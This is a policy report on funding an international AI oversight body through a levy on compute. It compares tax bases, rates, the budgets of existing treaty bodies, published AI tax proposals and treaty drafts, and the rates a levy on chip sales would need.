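# Designing a compute levy to fund international AI oversight

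## What a compute levy is and what it would pay for

A compute levy is a charge on the computing that companies and states use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), much like existing taxes on fuel, tobacco and electricity. It could fall on sales of the specialized processors that AI needs, on the hours those processors work, on the electricity that data centers draw, or on declared training runs, whose size the developer must report to a regulator. A government could spend the proceeds on anything, including an international body that checks compliance with an agreement on advanced AI. No such institution exists, so "oversight body" is a generic name. The agreement might only require developers to report what they build, or it might be a halt, which would stop or cap the development of more powerful AI while allowing some uses to continue.

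On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

### Compute, and why officials can count it

Compute means the processing that computers do to train and run AI systems, and also the hardware that does it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Most of this processing happens on AI accelerators (or AI chips), which are processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Processing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the size of a training run is the total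 number of FLOP it uses.

During training, a model learns from large amounts of data as computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is the running of the trained model each time a user sends it a request. A training run is one enormous job that ends, whereas inference is a stream of small jobs that continues for as long as the model has users, often across many copies at once. A charge on large training runs would therefore fall on a small group of developers, while a charge on accelerator time would reach everybody who uses AI.

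Chips differ widely in power, so a plain count of them is misleading. Capacity is usually measured instead in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal on the website If Anyone Builds It to ban superintelligent AI, defines that capacity as 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 accelerator-hours (an accelerator-hour is one accelerator made available or used for one hour), or about twelve days on 1,000 H100s. Real runs take longer, because chips rarely work at their peak rate. Chips also perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a developer could change the total by changing the number format. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format used, whichever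 is higher.

Data and algorithms are poorly suited to a levy because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Compute is physical, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make it governable, each of which would help a tax collector. Large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so authorities can detect it. They can measure it in chips, operations or hours. Sellers can refuse to supply it, so a state can withhold it from a buyer who does not pay. Finally, few firms make it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. The *Summary* of a draft agreement by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, adds that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC's machines come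 exclusively from one firm, ASML.

Counting hardware is easier than deciding which computing is AI-related, though. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine is AI-related if the search results later help to train a model. Unlike a levy on a data center's whole electricity bill, a levy on accelerators mostly avoids this question.

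### Bases, rates and purposes

The tax base is the quantity or value on which a levy is charged, such as the kilowatt-hours that an AI data center consumes. An ad valorem rate is a percentage of value, such as 1% of the price of each accelerator. A specific rate is a fixed sum per unit, such as five cents per accelerator-hour. The choice of rate matters more for AI than for most goods because prices and performance change so quickly. If the rental price of an accelerator halves, a percentage levy on rentals collects half as much per hour, while the five-cent charge collects the same amount but doubles as a share of the price the customer pays.

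Incidence means who ends up bearing the cost of a levy, which may not be whoever the law requires to pay it. If Nvidia pays a chip levy but raises its prices to match, cloud companies bear the cost, and may pass it on to their customers. Earmarking legally reserves revenue for one purpose, such as using a chip levy to fund an oversight body. Faivre and Cen point out that revenue can otherwise go to unrelated public spending. But earmarking prevents governments from moving the money when needs change. Deadweight loss is the value lost when a levy stops worthwhile activity, beyond the money the levy raises. If a university lab abandons a useful training run because of the extra cost, the government collects nothing from that run and nobody benefits from it.

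Faivre and Cen separate three purposes for taxing AI. A government may want to discourage harm by taxing it, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. It may want to move money from the firms that gain to the workers or neighbors who are worse off. Or it may want to fund the oversight that AI requires. A levy for an international oversight body has this last purpose, which affects how a legislature would set the rate. To set the right rate for discouraging an activity, officials need to estimate the harm that each unit does, and Faivre and Cen call such estimates "inherently speculative" for catastrophic risks. To fund an inspectorate, officials only have to divide its budget by the size of the tax base. On a hypothetical $100 billion of yearly chip sales, a budget of $500 million needs a rate of 0.5%.

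The purposes also conflict over time. If a levy succeeds in discouraging the activity it taxes, its base shrinks, leaving less money to fund inspectors. In practice any charge discourages the activity a little and raises a little money.

Faivre and Cen cite a precedent for making an industry pay for its own supervision. The US Food and Drug Administration funds part of its tobacco regulation with user fees on the companies it regulates. Faivre and Cen note that a user fee differs in law from a general tax, which gives the payer no specific benefit in return. They also see an advantage in recurring revenue that doesn't need a new vote each year, since annual appropriations follow political priorities, which can shift.

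### What an oversight body would spend money on

Inspectors are the obvious expense. Under the agreement that MIRI summarizes, which starts with the United States and China, on-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run above a set size. Either state could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit by neutral examiners modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The agency would also need staff to review reports. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, a state would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and hand over all the training code. If the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days, the run would count as approved. An understaffed review office would either delay legitimate runs or let them be approved without review.

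The levy would also pay for a register of chips. Sastry and colleagues include an international AI chip registry among their illustrative policies, and both drafts would oblige states to track sales and transfers of advanced chips. The drafts would also require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to move into declared facilities, which the longer draft expects within 120 days. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A threshold that low would cover universities and mid-sized companies as well as the largest firms, making the register a far bigger job than monitoring a few dozen large campuses.

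Declared sites also need monitoring between visits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, which could send readings remotely but would not show what the chips are computing. MIRI points to the cameras and sensors that nuclear inspectors already leave running at sites around the clock.

Laboratories would be the other large expense. MIRI's agreement provides for secure tests of new models, so that the thresholds can keep up with the technology, and for research into better ways of verifying what chips do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also raises the option of neutral data centers that rival states build and guard together, which would need a separate construction budget.

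Few cost estimates have been published. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for building verification features into chips. The most optimistic is tens of millions of dollars and two years, while the most pessimistic view is that it is impossible. The optimistic figure covers getting the technology into production at scale, but not the yearly cost of the inspectors, registers and laboratories that would accompany it.

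### Two illustrative budgets

Without a costed plan, the best guide is what comparable bodies spend. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and the destruction of weapons stocks, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a monitoring network for a test ban that is not yet in force. The figures come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the OPCW's budget decision (2025) and the CTBTO's *The Organization*. Dollar amounts use $1.10 to the euro, about the rate Reuters used in November 2026.

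| Body | Budget for 2026 | In US dollars | Of which verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, regular budget | €442.1m | about $486m | €171.4m (about $189m) |
| IAEA, all planned resources | €758.9m | about $835m | not comparable |
| OPCW | €82.9m | about $91m | €33.2m (about $37m) |
| CTBTO | $139.3m | $139m | in effect the whole budget |

The IAEA's verification work, known as safeguards, accounts for 39% of its operational regular budget. The larger IAEA figure includes the agency's aid to developing countries and €187.6 million of work that the regular budget does not cover and for which the agency has to seek donors.

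Based on these numbers, this report uses two illustrative budgets, US$500 million and US$2 billion a year, to compare the four possible bases. The lower budget would roughly fund a second IAEA, and it exceeds the approximately $365 million that the three bodies together spend on verification. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) reports that some 800 IAEA inspectors make almost 3,000 field visits and other checks a year, which puts the cost of safeguards at about $236,000 per inspector, including all support. At that rate, $500 million would pay for some 2,100 inspectors. AI specialists would cost more, since governments already struggle to compete with companies for them, but even at double the price the budget would cover more inspectors than the IAEA has.

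The upper figure, $2 billion, is four times the IAEA's regular budget, nearly three times the regular budgets of the three bodies combined, and well over half of the UN Secretariat's $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026 (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*). Inspectors alone could not plausibly absorb that much. The sum makes sense for a body that has to enforce a halt, with permanent monitoring at every large data center, its own test laboratories and computing, and perhaps those neutral facilities. It serves more to test whether a levy could raise that much than to forecast what oversight would need.

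The budgets of national AI bodies are too low to be a good guide to what international oversight would need. Faivre and Cen report that US appropriations for fiscal year 2026 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million of it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For 2027 NIST asked for $73 million, including an expanded CAISI. Even the full $10 million for CAISI is one-fiftieth of the lower illustrative budget. But CAISI, like Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly tests and studies models. Neither has to police a treaty or track where the world's chips are.

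### The default: assessed contributions

Treaty bodies are normally funded by assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments by member states. The members adopt a budget and divide it among themselves by an agreed scale. Most bodies borrow the UN's scale, which is based mainly on national income, with a minimum share for the poorest states and a maximum for the richest. The IAEA adjusts the UN shares by a coefficient, except those of the largest payer and the 21 smallest. The OPCW planned to raise €80.0 million of its €82.9 million for 2026 from assessed contributions. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would fund its agency the same way.

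The method needs no new tax or legal definition of an AI chip, and contributions do not fall when an industry shrinks. Its weakness is that governments pay late. In June 2026, *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) expressed deep concern that the agency could cover operations only until mid-August; more than half of its members had not paid. Pearls and Irritations attributes the problem to the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget and have increasingly paid late.

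The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid its full share (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the destruction of banned munitions in Syria was at risk.

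The IAEA's only sanction for late payment is the loss of voting rights, and it applies only to members more than two years in arrears. According to Pearls and Irritations, this has been enough to deter prolonged default, but an agency still cannot pay inspectors with money that has not arrived. The UN faced a further problem until June 2026, when the General Assembly ended a rule that required the organization to return unspent funds to member states even when those states had never paid the money in (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026).

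Member states also hold the totals down. The IAEA's 2026–27 budget has zero nominal growth, meaning it stays the same in euros from year to year regardless of inflation. The agency had asked for an inflation adjustment, and not getting it cost €51.0 million over the two years. In May 2026 the G-77 (2026), the main group of developing countries, described the 2027 update as another cut of 3.8%. Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap, but donors choose how the money is spent. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) called the agency's nuclear security work "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding".

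An AI oversight body would be more exposed to these problems. The United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin, so the two governments with the largest bills would also have the most sites to inspect, and either could easily slow the inspectors down by delaying payment. A levy attracts interest because its revenue would depend on the size of the industry being inspected instead of a yearly argument over dues. But if national treasuries collect the levy, Washington or Beijing could withhold the proceeds as easily as they withhold dues today. The levy's advantage over assessed contributions therefore depends on how the money reaches the oversight body after it is collected.

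## Published proposals for taxing AI and for funding international oversight

Politicians and researchers have published dozens of proposals for taxing AI, and a smaller group has drafted treaties that would create an international agency to supervise it. The two sets of proposals have mostly developed separately. The tax proposals would raise money for workers, households or public services inside one country, usually the United States. Two of the most detailed treaty drafts would bill governments, much as the IAEA does.

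### Taxes for domestic purposes

The longest catalog, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, describes 34 taxes that US local, state or federal governments could adopt, without recommending any of them. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, partly from selling AI infrastructure, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so if AI shifts income from wages to profits, revenue could fall while the economy grows. A practical argument for a compute levy is that AI companies have to buy chips and electricity even when they lose money.

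Ten of the 34 taxes fall on data centers, including taxes on their electricity, water, emissions and property and on cloud computing. Another ten fall on AI companies and their products, including taxes on revenue, on windfall profits and on tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Only two fall on chips: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The others would tax data or the replacement of workers, or would change general taxes such as capital gains tax. None of the 34 is a tax on declared training runs. Tax offices hold no records of these runs, which may be why.

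Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most radical federal bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. Companies would pay this tax in shares instead of money. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics would have to issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. If it later gave 10 million new shares to its staff, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more.

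A seven-member commission would vote the shares and put directors on company boards, with worker welfare and public safety among its goals. Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's market value each year on direct payments to Americans and on health care, education and housing. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* gives an estimate of $7 trillion for the government's stake. At that value, Congress could spend up to $350 billion a year, or 175 times the upper illustrative budget for an oversight body.

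Such a fund would still be poorly suited to paying inspectors, who need cash every month. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the fund could not be forced to sell shares to cover spending, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. A government that owned half the industry would also gain from its growth, which would conflict with a duty to enforce a halt.

The Sanders bill uses training compute to decide who pays, but not how much. It defines an "AI service" as developing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improved. This would put a FLOP threshold into US tax law, and a fee on training runs would need one too. However, the threshold is ten times the largest run that the treaty drafts described below would normally allow, so hardly any new model would reach it if a halt on those terms came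 into force.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on September 24 that would tax the largest technology companies. The taxes would fall on digital advertising revenue, on AI use as measured by the data it generates, and on the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund for job programs, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits, which would replace at least 75% of a worker's wage for 26 weeks. Kelly's office did not answer Roll Call's question about how much the taxes would raise. Neither this bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor at the time.

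The fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation, which it would repay to the Treasury over time. An oversight body could also start with a repayable appropriation, since it would need to hire inspectors and equip laboratories before a new levy had raised any money.

Kelly's earlier plan was closer to a compute levy. According to *In the News*, from Mark Kelly's Senate office, it suggested charges on "large-scale use of public resources, like power, water, and land" and on AI advertising profits and windfalls. It would also have kept the fund outside the normal appropriations process. A treaty body would value that protection at least as much as the money, because the IAEA and the OPCW have often had to wait for legislatures to pay.

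In a *TIME* article that her Senate office republished on May 27, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts calls for an excise tax on the energy that AI data centers use. The rate would rise with size: "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" (Fox Business, *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*). The revenue would help pay for health care, guaranteed jobs and education, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved a tax on data-center electricity. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two other federal proposals: Senator Ron Wyden's tax on the gross receipts of data-center operators, and Representative Greg Casar's token tax, whose rate would depend on the unemployment rate.

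Several tax specialists doubt that special taxes on AI are worthwhile. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that politicians are debating which tax to adopt before deciding what it is for. Leddy reports that they expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption without raising enough to fix the national debt, and that they would prefer to reform capital taxation as a whole. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favors a neutral tax code, warned that ending tax breaks for data centers could push investment overseas.

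The complaint about revenue has little force against a levy for an oversight body. The lower illustrative budget, $500 million, is one-sixtieth of Kelly's starting appropriation, and the levy's purpose is already clear because it has one known cost to cover. The worry about relocation still applies unless all the main countries that host the industry impose the levy.

### Charging the industry for its own regulators

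Some writers wanted to tax AI because of its dangers well before Congress took up its effect on jobs. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written when GPT-4 was the newest leading model, proposed a tax on training data to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most tasks. The revenue could go to redistribution and AI safety research. The hard part was finding a formula that would tax models that might lead to AGI but spare useful, narrow systems.

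One commenter on *Data Taxation* argued that most of the danger comes from the first company to reach a new level of ability. In the commenter's example, once GPT-5 was out, charging a billion dollars to train another model as strong as ChatGPT would make no difference to the risk. The commenter suggested taxing only the parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) above a moving threshold, for instance 30% of the leading model's total. If the leading model had 1 trillion parameters, the developer of a model with 300 billion would pay nothing, and the developer of a model with 800 billion would pay the levy on 500 billion.

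This would be a workable charge on training runs if models were measured in FLOP. It would be less suitable for funding a body with a fixed payroll, because revenue would depend on how many companies were close behind the leader each year.

Other writers have proposed spending AI taxes on safety, or using the tax code to encourage it. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* compares an earmarked AI tax to the US gasoline tax, which funds highways, and lists AI safety research among the possible uses. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama think tax policy could steer investment toward safer systems, because companies spend very little on safety (*Eyal & Arbel*, TaxProf Blog, 2025). Neither proposal is meant to fund inspectors.

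Faivre and Cen come much closer to a levy that funds international oversight. They start from existing laws, such as California's safety rules for the most advanced models. Governments can enforce such laws only if somebody monitors compliance, investigates breaches and updates the tests as models change. Companies can pay for their own compliance staff, but no single company will fully pay for shared tools such as common tests, auditing standards or incident databases, because its rivals would benefit too. A tax on the whole sector would make all of them contribute.

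They also see practical advantages in using the tax system. Tax offices already know how to assess and audit companies, and companies already know how to file. In the United States, Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most other AI legislation needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

Faivre and Cen think a tax meant to fund regulators should be low, but high enough to cover the cost of oversight. They suggest it could be charged on whatever activity creates the need for oversight, such as the compute used to train frontier models. This is close to a compute levy for inspectors, and it seems fair because the developers whose training runs need checking would pay for the checks.

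Faivre and Cen warn that lobbying could weaken the tax while legislators are drafting it, and that companies could move to places with lower rates. They also warn that taxing every kind of training would discourage smaller firms from adapting existing models for users such as hospitals and law offices, even where the adapted model would work better. A high threshold would avoid most of that problem.

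The larger difficulty is that these proposals are designed for national regulators. An international body has no tax office, no right to audit a company's accounts and no legislature that could pass a levy by simple majority. The argument for charging the industry still holds at the international level, but the argument that a levy could use existing tax systems holds only if national authorities collect the money and hand it over.

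### Who pays under the treaty drafts

The draft treaty on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Member states would fund its regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale adapted from the UN's. The agency's Executive Council would set a floor and a ceiling on each state's share. A low ceiling would shift costs from the largest payers to the other members. For example, if a state's share based on income were 30% and the ceiling were 22%, the other members would have to cover the remaining 8% of the budget, or $40 million of a $500 million budget.

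States that pay very little would have considerable power over the size of the budget. The Council would recommend a budget, but a conference in which every member has one vote would adopt it. Ten of the Council's fifteen seats would go to elected members, and most of its decisions would need only a majority. The United States and China could therefore lose votes on both the size of the budget and the ceiling. Together they already owe 45% of the IAEA's budget, and at the same shares they would owe $225 million of the lower illustrative budget or $900 million of the upper one. Members could also make voluntary contributions for safety research, training and similar work. Keeping inspections on the regular budget is sensible because donors could not then choose which inspections to pay for.

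MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have only the members of the agreement's Executive Council pay, on a scale that the Council sets. At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, so those two governments would fund the whole budget. If they split it evenly, each would pay $250 million a year under the lower illustrative budget or $1 billion under the upper one. Every other country could join without paying toward the common budget.

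The Council would adopt that budget by consensus, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to pay costs it had not accepted. That should make late payment less tempting, but either government could leave the inspectors without funds by refusing to agree on a budget. The common budget might also be smaller than a global agency's, since the two powers would run parallel verification efforts and the technical body would mainly coordinate. Much of the cost would then fall on national security and intelligence budgets, which a levy would not fund unless the legislature said so.

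Neither funding clause charges AI companies, but the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would produce most of the records that a levy needs. Within 120 days, states would have to register every large cluster of AI chips, listing its location, the type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and report the expected FLOP of any sizable training run before it began. A finance ministry could use these records to calculate a charge per chip or per FLOP. It would need other data to charge by the hour, because the register would not record how long the chips ran.

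Other proposals use access to chips as an incentive for states to take part. Belfield (2025) describes four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Governments would regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor those rules. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let states import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their domestic rules. The United States and its allies would run a joint project to build the most advanced AI.

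The import condition could also support a levy, though Belfield does not propose this. Members could make payment a requirement for certification, so that a state that fell behind would lose access to new chips. That would be a stronger sanction than the loss of voting rights at the IAEA, but it would have the least effect on a country that makes its own chips. Belfield also expects regulators to deal with only five to ten very large companies, which would make collection simpler. He writes that building the data center for a leading training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Even a $2 billion inspectorate would cost at most about 1% of that sum in a year.

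The rest of the literature covers verification in more detail than funding. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the policies in eight proposed international agreements by how they would verify and enforce compliance, and one source lists up to a hundred policies. The survey leaves out papers on institutional design, where one would expect to find a budget. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers several more schemes, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" with FLOP limits and chip registries, and a conditional AI safety treaty with mutual verification.

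According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, all of these schemes depend on technical mechanisms that regulators cannot yet rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. A levy per FLOP has the same weakness. Until such meters work, tax officials would mostly have to rely on developers' declarations, checked against chip counts and electricity bills.

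### The UN's voluntary contribution

The UN Secretary-General has proposed contributions from technology companies to help countries use AI, though not to fund oversight. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out ways to help countries that lack the necessary computers, data and skills. It proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which would first help the least equipped countries over two to four years. Governments and philanthropists would supply most of the money, and a group of large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions".

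The Secretary-General describes this contribution as donation-based, not as a tax. Raising $500 million a year would take $1 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $5 trillion at the lower one, and raising $2 billion would take $4 trillion to $20 trillion. The report compares the idea to the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, a global health fund. Unitaid has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, an average of about $130 million a year, or roughly a quarter of the illustrative $500 million budget.

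Voluntary contributions might work for training programs, but they would be a bad way to pay inspectors. Companies could stop giving after an unwelcome finding. Donors would also sit on the fund's steering committee. The United Nations would guard against too much commercial influence, but a company should have no seat on the body that inspects it. The fund would also close once it had met its goals, whereas inspections would have to continue for as long as the agreement did.

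Another of the report's options looks more useful for oversight. In a scheme that funds vaccines, donor governments make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges to raise the money immediately. An oversight body could fund its laboratories and first chip register the same way. But governments might pay their pledges late, as many already do with their assessed contributions, which are also legally binding.

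### Combining a compute charge with an oversight budget

No published proposal appears to fully combine a charge on compute with funding for an international oversight body. Economists and investors are increasingly interested in a "compute tax" on training and running AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized by PYMNTS. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the international minimum corporate tax deal so that the most profitable companies pay more tax everywhere. However, this tax would be on profits, and its purpose is to protect national governments' revenue.

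Part of the explanation is probably that tax proposals and treaty proposals respond to different worries. Tax proposals respond to voters who fear for their jobs and their electricity bills; Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Treaty proposals draw on arms control, where governments are the parties and pay the costs. Scher and colleagues say they value precedents as evidence that a mechanism is politically and practically feasible, and arms control has less precedent for a levy on the inspected industry than for assessed contributions.

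Using a tax on AI to fund international oversight would require a treaty article obliging each member to tax an agreed base, either on top of its assessed share or in place of it, and national laws for collecting the money and passing it on. None of the proposals below includes both the treaty article and the national laws.

| Proposal | Base | Rate | Collector | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Shares of companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | Half of all shares | US Treasury | Direct payments, health care, education, housing |
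| Kelly bill, as Roll Call describes it | Digital advertising revenue, AI use, excess profits | Not reported | US government | Job programs, small businesses, unemployment benefits |
| Warren's tax, as Fox Business quotes it | Energy used by data centers | Rises with size | US government | Health care, jobs, education |
| *Data Taxation* | Training data | Higher for models that might lead to AGI | Governments | Redistribution, AI safety research |
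| Faivre and Cen | Several, including frontier training compute | Enough to fund oversight | National tax authorities | National AI regulators |
| If Anyone Builds It | Member states' shares on a UN-derived scale | Floor and ceiling set by the Council | International agency | Verification and the agency's other regular work |
| Scher and colleagues | Shares of Council members, at first the US and China | Set by the Council | The coalition | The coalition's regular budget, including its technical body |
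| United Nations | Technology transactions | 0.01–0.05%, voluntary | Global Fund for AI | AI capacity in the least equipped countries |
| Windfall Trust | Corporate profits | Rises with profitability | National tax authorities | National budgets |

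## A levy on advanced chip sales

Chip sales are the easiest of the four bases to find, because few companies design and make AI accelerators and most of them publish accounts. It is harder to decide which company in the supply chain should pay and how to treat chips that are never sold.

### From design to data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group counts AI chips, covers six chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. All other designers together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. A levy on designers would therefore have six large payers, four of them American, and perhaps a dozen small ones.

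The designers hire other companies, mostly TSMC, to make the chips. A levy on the foundry would fall almost entirely on one company, but it would tax a much smaller value. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 accelerator costs about $6,400 to produce, including its memory, and Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A levy on production cost would therefore need a rate about five times as high as a levy on the sale price to raise the same money. Taiwan is also not a UN member, so its tax office might be collecting for a body that Taiwan could not join.

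Packaging comes next, when a factory joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Phone chips can come off the same production lines, but they don't use this memory, so packaging is where an inspector can most easily recognize an AI chip. That makes it a good place to count chips, even if the packaging company doesn't pay the levy.

Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build most of the chips into servers. An eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than the chips alone, so a percentage levy on servers would also tax the networking parts, the ordinary processors and the case. Dozens of companies would pay the levy instead of six.

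Customs offices could collect the levy from whoever imports the chip or server, and they already record the value and origin of goods. But a chip used in the country where it was made never passes through customs, while others cross several borders, for example from Taiwan to a server plant in Mexico and on to Texas. The levy would need a rule for charging each chip only once.

The data center is at the end of the chain. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, so five payers would cover most of the base. The rest belongs to many smaller clouds, companies, universities and governments. This group is growing. Nvidia's data-center sales outside the largest cloud companies were $47.5 billion in the latest quarter, up 195% in a year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

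Chip designers seem best placed to pay the levy because there are few of them, they know exactly what they shipped and to whom, and their prices already include most of a chip's value.

### What rate would raise the money

Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026. Four such quarters would total $430 billion, but part of that comes from cables and switches. Epoch AI finds that chips and servers have made up 80–85% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in recent years, so a levy on accelerators alone would have an annual base of about $344 billion, using the lower share.

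Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, is the second-largest seller. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives its AI chip revenue as $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, with a forecast of $21.7 billion for the fourth. If accelerators still make up about 65% of that revenue, as they did in 2025, the third-quarter figure adds roughly $43 billion a year. AMD does not report its accelerator sales separately, but Epoch AI estimates them at around $2 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or $8 billion a year. They have probably grown since then, but they are too small to change the result.

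Officials need to know how much capacity is sold to set a fixed sum per chip. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025: 2.96 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei, which add up to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, which would put the third quarter of 2026 at around 9 million. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in that quarter, which fits this trend because it is about twice Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025.

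| Base, at a yearly pace | Size | Rate for $500 million | Rate for $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia data-center revenue | $430 billion | 0.12% | 0.46% |
| Accelerators from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD | $396 billion | 0.13% | 0.51% |
| Capacity, at the pace of late 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | $28 each | $111 each |
| Capacity, at the estimated pace of autumn 2026 | 36 million H100-equivalents | $14 each | $56 each |

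These rates are very low. Nvidia's net income in the latest quarter was $65.3 billion, or about $718 million a day, so the lower budget is less than one day of its profit and the upper budget less than three. The necessary rate has also fallen quickly because Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in a year. A year earlier, raising $500 million would have required a 0.24% levy on that revenue.

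The percentage rates are more reliable than the fixed sums because the rates come mostly from published accounts. The fixed sums depend on Epoch AI's estimates of capacity, most of which have a range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the total were off by that much, the $14 charge would have to be anywhere from about $9 to $21. Once designers had to declare their shipments, officials could replace the estimate with a count.

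### A percentage of the price or a fixed sum per unit

The two kinds of rate would divide the cost of the levy quite differently. The next table applies the rates for the lower budget, 0.13% and $14 per H100-equivalent, to six chips, using prices and capacities from Epoch AI's production data and its other estimates. The prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are what the companies pay their suppliers.

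| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent | Levy at 0.13% | Levy at $14 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 | $16 | $4 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 | $33 | $14 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 | $16 | $18 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 | $16 | $32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 | $5 | $9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 | $26 | $11 |

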